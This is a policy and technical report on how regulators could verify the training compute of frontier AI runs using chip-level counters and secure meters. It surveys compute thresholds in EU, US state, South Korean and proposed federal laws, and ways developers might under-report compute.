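# Hardware features needed for domestic licensing and reporting of frontier AI training runs

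## What does a regulator need to confirm about a training run?

Several governments have written or proposed rules for advanced AI models based on how much computation was used to make them. A developer whose model passes a set amount must tell a regulator, and under some proposals would need permission before starting. So far, regulators mostly take the developer's word for the amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed making AI chips produce this evidence or stop working without a permit. The hardware features a country needs for companies under its own laws depend on exactly what its regulator has to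 confirm.

### Accelerators, clusters and FLOP

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. A training run is the computation that produces them. A program feeds examples through the model, measures how far off the output was, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals. One such step is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty applies. (10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.)

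Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for it, such as NVIDIA's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. One accelerator of the kind common in 2023 would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so developers join many of them into a cluster. The links between chips must be very fast because each chip holds only a slice of the model and has to keep exchanging intermediate results with the others. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described training on hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Clusters have since grown much larger. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Because electricity and cooling are limited, developers now spread clusters of that size across several data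 centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

A chip's maker quotes a peak speed in FLOP per second. Training runs never reach it, because chips wait for data from memory or for other chips to finish, and hardware breaks down. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. The calculations here assume 40%, a reasonable round figure for a large run.

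### How many chips does 10^26 FLOP take?

There are two ways to work out a run's training compute. One starts from the model: as a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word-fragment of training text. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of running time

A regulator has an interest in measuring a training run by its hardware, because only the developer knows the size of the model and its training data, whereas chips are physical objects that somebody bought and installed.

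Analysts usually express computing capacity in terms of NVIDIA's H100 chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. With the more precise 16-bit numbers, its peak is about half that, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29,000 chips for 100 days, or half as many chips for twice as long.

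Newer chips reduce those numbers. In November 2026 NVIDIA reported that it had shipped its Vera Rubin system, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA lists each GPU's training speed as 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and far higher at lower precision.

| Chip and number format | Peak, FLOP per second | Chip-days for 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | about 10^15 | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
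| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 723,000 | 7,200 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 165,000 | 1,650 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 83,000 | 830 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because developers tend to keep some of the arithmetic in more precise formats and 40% utilization is harder to sustain on such a fast chip. Still, the same 10^26 FLOP could occupy about a hundred Rubin racks or closer to a dozen, depending on the number format, because a FLOP count treats 4-bit and 16-bit operations alike. So a regulator who knows only how many chips a company has and how long it ran them can be wrong about the total by a factor of almost nine, even if the company reported both accurately.

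### Why laws count compute at all

Legislators care about what a model can do, which is hard to establish before the model exists. Training compute is easier to monitor and control. Ansari, summarizing earlier work, gives three reasons: large runs need conspicuous amounts of equipment and power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Compute also correlates with capability, up to a point. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance.

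Training compute is only loosely related to capability, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. They can also improve a finished model with additional training that typically costs less than 1% of the original run, or let it compute for longer when it answers a question, which adds no training compute. Ansari cites another method, described by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold.

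Better measurement would not fix most of these problems, because they come from the rule itself. The teacher model is a partial exception. Its own training run is above the threshold, so the regulator would find out about it if the law covered unreleased models and every large run were sure to come to the regulator's attention.

### Reporting and licensing

Under a reporting requirement, a developer must tell the regulator about a training run and its size. Shavit says the purpose of reporting is to make regulators aware of new capabilities. If the run also requires a license, the developer must get approval before starting it, and that approval can carry conditions, such as better security against model theft or more access for auditors.

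Reporting and licensing require different evidence. A report describes what has already happened, and correcting an error in it is useful even if the correction comes late. A regulator grants a license before the run has used any compute, so it has to approve a planned amount of training compute and then check whether the developer kept to it. This difference shows in Ansari's readiness ratings, which list compute reporting as something regulators could operate now and hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development.

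Behind both duties are three claims that a regulator would like to be able to confirm:

- Accuracy: the total that the developer reported for a run is right.
- Completeness: the developer left no large run out.
- Permission: the developer had approval in hand before the run began.

Under reporting rules, a regulator needs to confirm that a developer's reports are accurate and cover every run. Under licensing rules, it also needs to confirm that each run has a permit. The first two checks are still necessary because a permit for one run does little if the developer can understate that run or start another in secret.

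### What a single chip can record

According to Ansari, the H100 already measures operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw, and the data that passes between it and other chips or the host computer. Engineers use these performance counters to find out why a program is slow. The user can reset them, so a regulator can't yet use them as evidence against the user, but we assume for now that they are perfectly reliable.

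Even then, the chip would have no record of what the work was for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The chip also can't identify the model, because it multiplies the slice of numbers it receives in the same way whether that slice belongs to the licensed model, a second model or last month's experiment.

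| Claim | What one chip could record | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its own operations and data transfers | Which other chips worked on the same model, and which of the operations count toward it |
| Completeness | Whether it was busy | How many other chips there are, where they are and what they did |
| Permission | When it was busy, if it has a clock that the user cannot change, and whether it held a permit | What the developer intended to train, and whether the permit covers this work |

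A single chip helps least in confirming that a developer's report is complete. Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips includes tracking them through the supply chain because an owner could otherwise declare fewer chips than it has. Monitoring only the well-known companies would not be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

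If all the chips a developer can access performed fewer than 10^26 operations in total over the period in question, then no training run of that size took place on them. A regulator can confirm this from the chips' operation counts without knowing what the chips were used for. This test would clear a great many smaller companies, but it can't clear a company whose ordinary business takes it over the threshold several times a year.

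### A false report from 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer trains a new model for 100 days on 100,000 accelerators of the H100's speed, but tells the regulator that only 20% of them were training it while the rest answered customers' requests. At 40% utilization, the reported 20,000 chips would have performed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under a threshold of 10^26. The true figure is about 3.5 × 10^26, and the run crossed the threshold on its 29th day.

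This is a modest fleet by current standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers each used the equivalent of about 600,000 to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The same scenario would take 25,000 Rubin chips using 16-bit numbers, and NVIDIA has announced a Japanese project with 27,500. At its true total, the run would be large but not a record. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It was the first model known to have passed 10^26, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

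The cover story is also believable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users. A claim of 80% for customers is high, but a company with a popular product could credibly make it. It could also call the extra work experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

In this example, the developer declared the run, so it left none out, but its accuracy claim is wrong by a factor of five. If developers need a license starting at 10^26 FLOP, the permission claim is also false, because this developer never applied for one.

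Reliable counters on every chip would not be enough to expose the lie. Each would show about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP after 100 days, for a total of 3.5 × 10^26, but the developer could accept that total and say that four-fifths of it went to customers. To establish which operations belonged to which job, the regulator would need some record connecting the chips to one another or to the finished model.

A regulator could try to infer training compute from the quality of the model, but the estimate would be rough. Epoch AI did something similar in its search for models above 10^25 FLOP. Where developers had published too little, it estimated training compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried the method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size around the developer's reported figure gives a range from about 3 ×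 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. An unexpectedly good model might be grounds for asking questions, but it would not prove much, particularly if the developer says its researchers have found a more efficient method.

### The compliance-minded developer

How strong the checks must be depends on who might cheat. Domestic regulators usually deal with compliance-minded developers, companies that generally obey the law and fear penalties but will under-report or take shortcuts when they expect to benefit and get away with it. Licensing may delay them by months while competitors continue, and reporting may bring safety duties they would rather avoid. But they also have known addresses, customers, and employees who know what the chips were doing.

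Shavit describes a similar actor using a term from cryptography, the "covert adversary", who breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also counts a company evading regulation as an adversary in the engineering sense, and distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. But Shavit's covert adversary can be a government with skilled hackers, which his design has to withstand, while a compliance-minded developer is a weaker opponent with more to lose.

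A chip smuggler has already broken the law to get the hardware and will not file a report for anyone to check. A rival state can take chips apart in its own laboratories, and no domestic court can punish it.

The compliance-minded developer's likely methods are cheaper and easier to explain away. It might assume a low utilization figure, leave a late stage of training out of the total, or record training chips as serving customers, as in the example. If the chips carried meters or permits, Ansari expects such commercial actors to attack mostly through software, by altering firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip) where its protections are weak, rearranging work so that it does not look like training, or exploiting mistakes in how the chip checks a license. He thinks existing techniques, including signed firmware and a secure startup process, can in principle deal with these attacks.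 The H100 already has both in some form.

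## What do current laws and bills require developers to report or get approved?

Five enacted laws in Europe, the United States and South Korea set duties for developers according to a model's training compute. All five let developers start a training run without approval, and most don't require developers to tell a regulator how much compute they used. Their compute thresholds mainly determine which developers must write safety plans and report accidents. Duties that depend more heavily on measurement, such as getting permission to train or filing monthly reports on how compute was used, appear only in American bills and outlines, none of which had become law by December 8, 2026.

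### The EU's notification duty

The EU AI Act has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to Ansari, the developer's main duties are then to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents.

The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it, whichever comes first. Developers plan the compute for a large run well ahead, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main run begins, so they can give notice before training starts. This is a reporting requirement, not a licensing one, because the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

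Of the five laws, the EU's most directly requires a compute figure. The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer must also keep technical documentation that states the training compute and the length of training, and the Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. The developer calculates the compute figure itself, and the guidelines accept an estimate based on either the hardware or the size of the model and its training data.

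These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it as developers use more compute. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

### Three American states and South Korea

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

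California's SB 53, which came first, requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. None of these documents has to include the number of operations used in training. Each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and it files nothing if it concludes that it hasn't.

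New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Some differences remain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office at the state's financial regulator.

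Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law follows the same model and adds yearly independent audits. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan, which is different from checking whether it counted its compute correctly.

South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, set in its enforcement decree, together with tests of how advanced and risky the system is. The developer must assess and reduce risks over the system's life, prepare for accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

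| Law | Training compute | What the regulator receives | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Notice within two weeks, compute figures on request, incident reports | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Incident reports; from large developers, quarterly summaries of internal risks | January 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | Results of risk management | January 2026 |
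| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Incident reports; from large developers, ownership statements | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Incident reports and a disclosure filing | January 2027; safety plans and audits January 2028 |

California trusts companies to disclose evidence and lets government bodies check it. According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the things to check are the companies' claims about risks and about how well their safety practices work. Training compute brings a developer into this system but matters much less after that. A company approaching the threshold for the first time therefore has the most to gain from under-reporting. One that has already released several models above 10^26 FLOP gains little by hiding another, because its safety plan is already public and its quarterly summaries are already due.

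### What a tenfold lower threshold changes

The developer in the earlier example used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP but reported 7 × 10^25. In California, that false figure would keep the model outside the law. EU law would still cover the model, because even the false figure is seven times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the run passes on its third day. To escape the EU's duties, the developer would have to claim that more than 97% of the chips' work had nothing to do with the new model, which would be hard to explain to anyone who knew what the company had built.

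A lower threshold makes it less useful for a large developer to lie about its compute, but it also covers many smaller runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. In the same time, it would take about 720 Rubin chips, or ten racks, using 16-bit numbers, and at the chips' peak 4-bit speed it could fit on little more than one rack. A regulator using a 10^25 threshold can measure the largest developers' compute less precisely, but it needs to know much more about who owns even a few racks.

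### The federal rules that came and went

The United States once had a federal reporting rule that required more than state laws do now. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

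The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and its machines had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Cluster reporting helps with completeness because a regulator learns about the hardware even if nobody has declared a run on it. But the cutoff was high. A cluster half that size reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days at 40% utilization, and its owner would not have had to report it as a cluster.

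In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reporting duties quarterly. Companies would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations and any qualifying cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect.

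Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run this kind of reporting and that cloud companies can take part. He adds that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company tried to mislead. Both points seem fair. The order lasted fifteen months and involved few companies, all of which had reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

The Trump administration has since turned to voluntary reviews of new models before release. In late July 2026, it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model under that scheme (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

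### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues want to bring back federal duties, this time by statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning toward it. It also sorts developers by money:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained a model above the threshold or started to. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
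- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and normally send the government a summary of internal risks every three months.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety practices continuously.

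Revenue and spending are much easier to check than FLOP, because companies already keep accounts of both. The bill lists what developers must report about each new model, including the languages it supports, but the list does not include training compute. The outside organizations would have access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems, so they could examine its compute logs, but their job under the bill is to judge whether the developer is managing catastrophic risk well enough.

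One provision resembles a license in that a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not any particular model, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no stated power to refuse it. A regulator could verify compliance by checking the public list of filers. A newcomer gets 90 days to file after it first qualifies as large, and a 100-day training run started on the day it qualified would be nine-tenths finished by that deadline.

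The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Chip-level evidence could matter most for this part of the bill. After such an order, the developer's chips would probably stay busy with lawful work, such as customers' requests and other models. The regulator would want to know that work on one particular model had stopped, which can't be established by a counter that shows only how many operations each chip performed.

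The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to lower the threshold.

The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If it did pass, it would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

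### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's waiting period

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model's release if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

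Critics thought the bar was far too high. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft's blocking power applied to release and use, so enforcing it would require tests of the finished model, but the regulator would not need to know when training began.

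Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. The legislation would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His outline doesn't include the definitions a bill would need.

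Both ideas depend on dates. To block a run before it starts, the regulator has to hear about it in advance and be able to show later that the developer did not begin early. To enforce the waiting period, the regulator needs to know when the developer finished a model and when the developer's researchers first used that model to build another. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and keep improving it afterward, so someone has to decide which copy starts the waiting period. A trustworthy record of when a particular set of weights existed would then be useful, and it wouldn't require a FLOP count.

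### California's monthly reports

The newest proposal, California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would also require the most measurement. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, showing how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The governor's emergency services office could limit the compute used to build more capable systems and require that a minimum share go to reducing risks.

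The limits target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that developers would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others, and that the office would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name. The legislature will take it up in 2027.

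The earlier example involved a false report of the split between uses. Under today's state laws, a company would misreport the split to stay below a threshold. Becker's bill would limit the split itself, so every covered company would have a reason to misreport it every month.

Small errors would also matter. A developer with a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range for the leading companies, performs about 10^27 FLOP a month at 40% utilization. Moving one percentage point of that compute from one category to another would hide 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model at the EU's threshold, and moving ten points would hide 10^26 FLOP.

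Some of the categories can't be told apart by chip activity alone. The pattern of work on the chips might let a verifier distinguish training from answering customers' queries, but it doesn't show what the training is for, and a single run may teach a model both to resist misuse and to write better code. The verifier would also need to see job descriptions, code and research plans. Data Governance Signal expects the reports to depend on developers' internal records of how they allocate compute, and neither outlet mentions a requirement for special hardware.

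### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development.

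Enforcing a ban on models with certain traits requires testing what a model can do, and the total compute used in training is at most a reason to run those tests. A pause on development is harder to verify. The regulator would have to be confident that no large run was taking place anywhere in the country, including at companies that had never filed a report. It would need a list of the country's large clusters, much like the one the government began to collect under the 2023 executive order.

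### Matching duties to evidence

None of the five enacted laws requires a chip to count, sign or block anything, and none requires an independent measurement of compute. The FRONTIER Act would not change that. Becker's bill would have an outsider verify compute figures, but that could mean an auditor reading the developer's own logs. The evidence that each kind of duty calls for differs a good deal:

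| Duty | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Report that a model passed a threshold | EU AI Act | A one-time total for each model, most precise near the threshold |
| Register as a developer | FRONTIER Act, New York | Company records; no compute measurement |
| Report how compute was used | Keeping Human Control of AI Act | A monthly split between uses, covering all the developer's chips |
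| Get clearance before training | Amodei's outline | Proof of the date on which the run began, and its planned and actual totals |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next | Amodei's outline, Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Proof of when the model was finished and when that use began |
| Stop work on one model | FRONTIER Act emergency order | Proof that this model's training stopped while other work continued |
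| Pause all advanced development | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A list of large clusters, and evidence that none of them hosted a large run |

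## How can a chip count the operations it performs?

An AI chip does its arithmetic in blocks of fixed size, which makes the operations easy to count. An H100 has 132 processing units, each with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results. On the first NVIDIA chips with tensor cores, one instruction multiplied two 16-by-16 grids, which always takes 8,192 floating-point operations (FLOP). A circuit could add one to a register each time this instruction runs, and each increment would represent 8,192 FLOP. Existing performance counters do something close to this. A regulator would have to stop the chip's owner from altering the tally. It would also have to decide which operations count toward the legal threshold, because the same training run can fall above or below 10^26 FLOP depending on which are included.

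### What today's counters record

NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists the main counters that monitoring software can read, and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* defines several of them. Most are percentages of clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work), not running totals.

| Counter | What it records | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Processing-unit activity | Share of cycles in which a unit had any work at all | Whether the chip was busy, but not how much arithmetic it did |
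| Tensor-core activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were running | The amount of matrix arithmetic, if the number format is known |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which the chip's memory was moving data | Whether the chip was waiting for data |
| Link traffic | Data sent to and from other chips and the host computer | Whether the chip was working with others |

NVIDIA's more detailed profiling tools can count the operations themselves, separately for each number format. But they slow a program down, and engineers use them on one job at a time. To monitor thousands of chips continuously, operators use NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). They select counters by number and set how often to read them. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* states that not every chip supports every counter. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes another NVIDIA program, which collects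 DCGM readings from every machine in a customer's fleet. A large developer could therefore already keep a record for each of its chips without buying new hardware.

Turning these readings into FLOP takes one more step. Five NVIDIA engineers, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, worked out a formula that needs only tensor-core activity and the chip's clock speed:

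utilization = share of cycles with tensor cores running × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The clock speed matters because chips slow down when they get hot or draw too much power. If an H100's tensor cores run for half of all cycles while its clock is at 80% of the maximum, utilization is 40%. The regulator can multiply this by the chip's peak speed and running time as before.

The formula omits operations performed outside the tensor cores, but matrix multiplication, which runs on them, accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model. Avoiding the count by training on the rest of the chip would be slow, because the H100's ordinary arithmetic units perform 256 operations per cycle, compared with 4,096 for its tensor cores.

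### Why the readings are weak evidence

A developer who wants to under-report can reset the performance counters or not collect the readings. DCGM's tensor-core readings are averages over 30 seconds at most, so if nobody collects them for a day, that day's operations go unrecorded. DCGM also has a test command that feeds invented values into some fields. The log that a regulator receives is an ordinary file, so the developer can delete lines from it.

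Such a log is still useful because it catches honest mistakes, and someone at the company would have to falsify it deliberately. But it can't settle a dispute in which the developer has a reason to lie.

### What a secure meter would add

A secure meter counts the same kinds of events, but the chip's owner can't alter the count. The fullest description is in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. In its account, the total can only go up until the meter is reset, which is possible only under agreed circumstances, such as when a regulator renews a license. The total is also kept when the chip loses power. The chip signs its readings with a key that the owner can't extract, so an outsider can check where they came from.

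An H100 at full speed performs so many operations that a 64-bit register counting each one would overflow in about five hours and restart from zero. An 80-bit register would last for decades, as would a smaller one that counted operations in large enough blocks.

The chip must also save the total somewhere permanent. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, perhaps once an hour. With hourly saves alone, an owner who cut the power every 59 minutes could train for months without the saved total rising. The researchers' proposed fixes include adding a capacitor, which stores enough charge for the chip to save the latest count when the power is cut, and rounding the total up at every restart. If the chip added a full hour's worth of operations each time, ten restarts during a 100-day run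 would inflate the count by only about 0.4%.

Somebody also has to choose what to count. The workshop report names five candidates:

- arithmetic operations
- all instructions
- tensor-core use
- data moved to and from the chip's own memory
- data sent off the chip

The number of arithmetic operations is the obvious measure for a compute threshold, and other measures, such as traffic between chips, help to interpret it. A chip that performed 10^21 operations but sent almost no data to neighboring chips was probably not helping to train a large model. If it sent a lot of data, it may have been.

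No AI chip on sale has a secure meter for counting operations. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no working prototypes. He considers adapting the chip's existing counters the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest against a determined cheater, because users can access those counters through the firmware.

### Number formats and integers

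The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend the same rule in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center. They argue that a model trained with 32-bit operations is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

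Applying the rule requires knowing which number format the chip used, but the counter records only that the tensor cores were running. A GB200, the chip generation before Rubin, can do up to twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and up to four times as many with 4-bit numbers. If a developer used 4-bit arithmetic for a run of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP but told the regulator it was 16-bit, the same counter readings would give a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

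Large runs increasingly mix number formats. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 GB200s that combined 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic but used only 16-bit arithmetic during debugging. To interpret the total, they needed to know how many operations the run had performed in each format. When those counts are missing, Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator assume every operation used the smallest format in the run, which tends to overestimate the total. A secure meter could avoid this problem by counting operations in each format separately.

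The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, whereas California's covers "integer or floating-point operations". The H100 can multiply 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a meter that ignored integers would give developers a reason to train with them. Few do so today, but some researchers have built models whose weights take only two values, which replaces most multiplication with addition. For one such design, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula, 6 × weights × tokens (the words and word-fragments of the training text), could fall as low as 0.16. That figure is hard to defend as an operation count, because they derived it from the energy that each operation uses, and an addition that uses little energy is still an operation. If a regulator accepted it, a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be counted as 2.4 × 10^24, well below even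 the EU threshold.

### Zeros, recomputed steps and repeated work

Even with the format settled, the operations that a chip performs differ from the ones that the formula predicts. The main reasons are:

Chips multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size. When a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the software pads it with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. For large matrices with well-chosen dimensions, Pedersen and colleagues measured 2–3% extra work from padding on average and about 9% at most. With awkward dimensions, the average was around 5% and the maximum about 12%.

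**Sparse models.** Some developers set many of a model's weights to zero. NVIDIA's chips can skip half of the weights if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, but software can also store the zeros and multiply by them. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), a study of training such models, calculates two operation totals for each run, one for only the nonzero weights and one for a full model of the same shape. The second total is twice the first if half the weights are zero, and ten times the first if 90% are. Erben and colleagues would count only the nonzero weights, so on a chip that didn't skip the zeros, an accurate meter would show more than the legal total.

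**Recomputed activations.** During training, the model processes an example in a forward pass, then works backward through its layers to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs the intermediate results, or activations, from the forward pass. These take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token and the backward pass about four, which is where the 6 comes from. Recomputing everything adds another two, for a total of eight. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reported 8.32 in practice, mainly for this reason. The EU guidelines let developers leave recomputation out of the count, and California's definition doesn't mention it.

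When a chip breaks down, the developer usually restarts the run from the last saved copy and repeats the work done since. On the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3, something failed about every three hours, yet Erben and colleagues put the loss of utilization at only about 1%. Part of that loss was probably waiting time, which adds no operations to the count. Clusters of 100,000 chips have a failure roughly every half hour, so their operators have to save more often to keep the loss that small.

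A developer may also train for weeks, dislike the result and go back to an earlier copy of the model. The guidelines exclude exploratory research from the total, and Erben and colleagues would exclude any branch that didn't lead to the final model, but a chip would count the operations in both.

### One run, seven totals

Take a model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% below the American threshold. Other reasonable ways of counting give different answers:

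| What the total includes | FLOP | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
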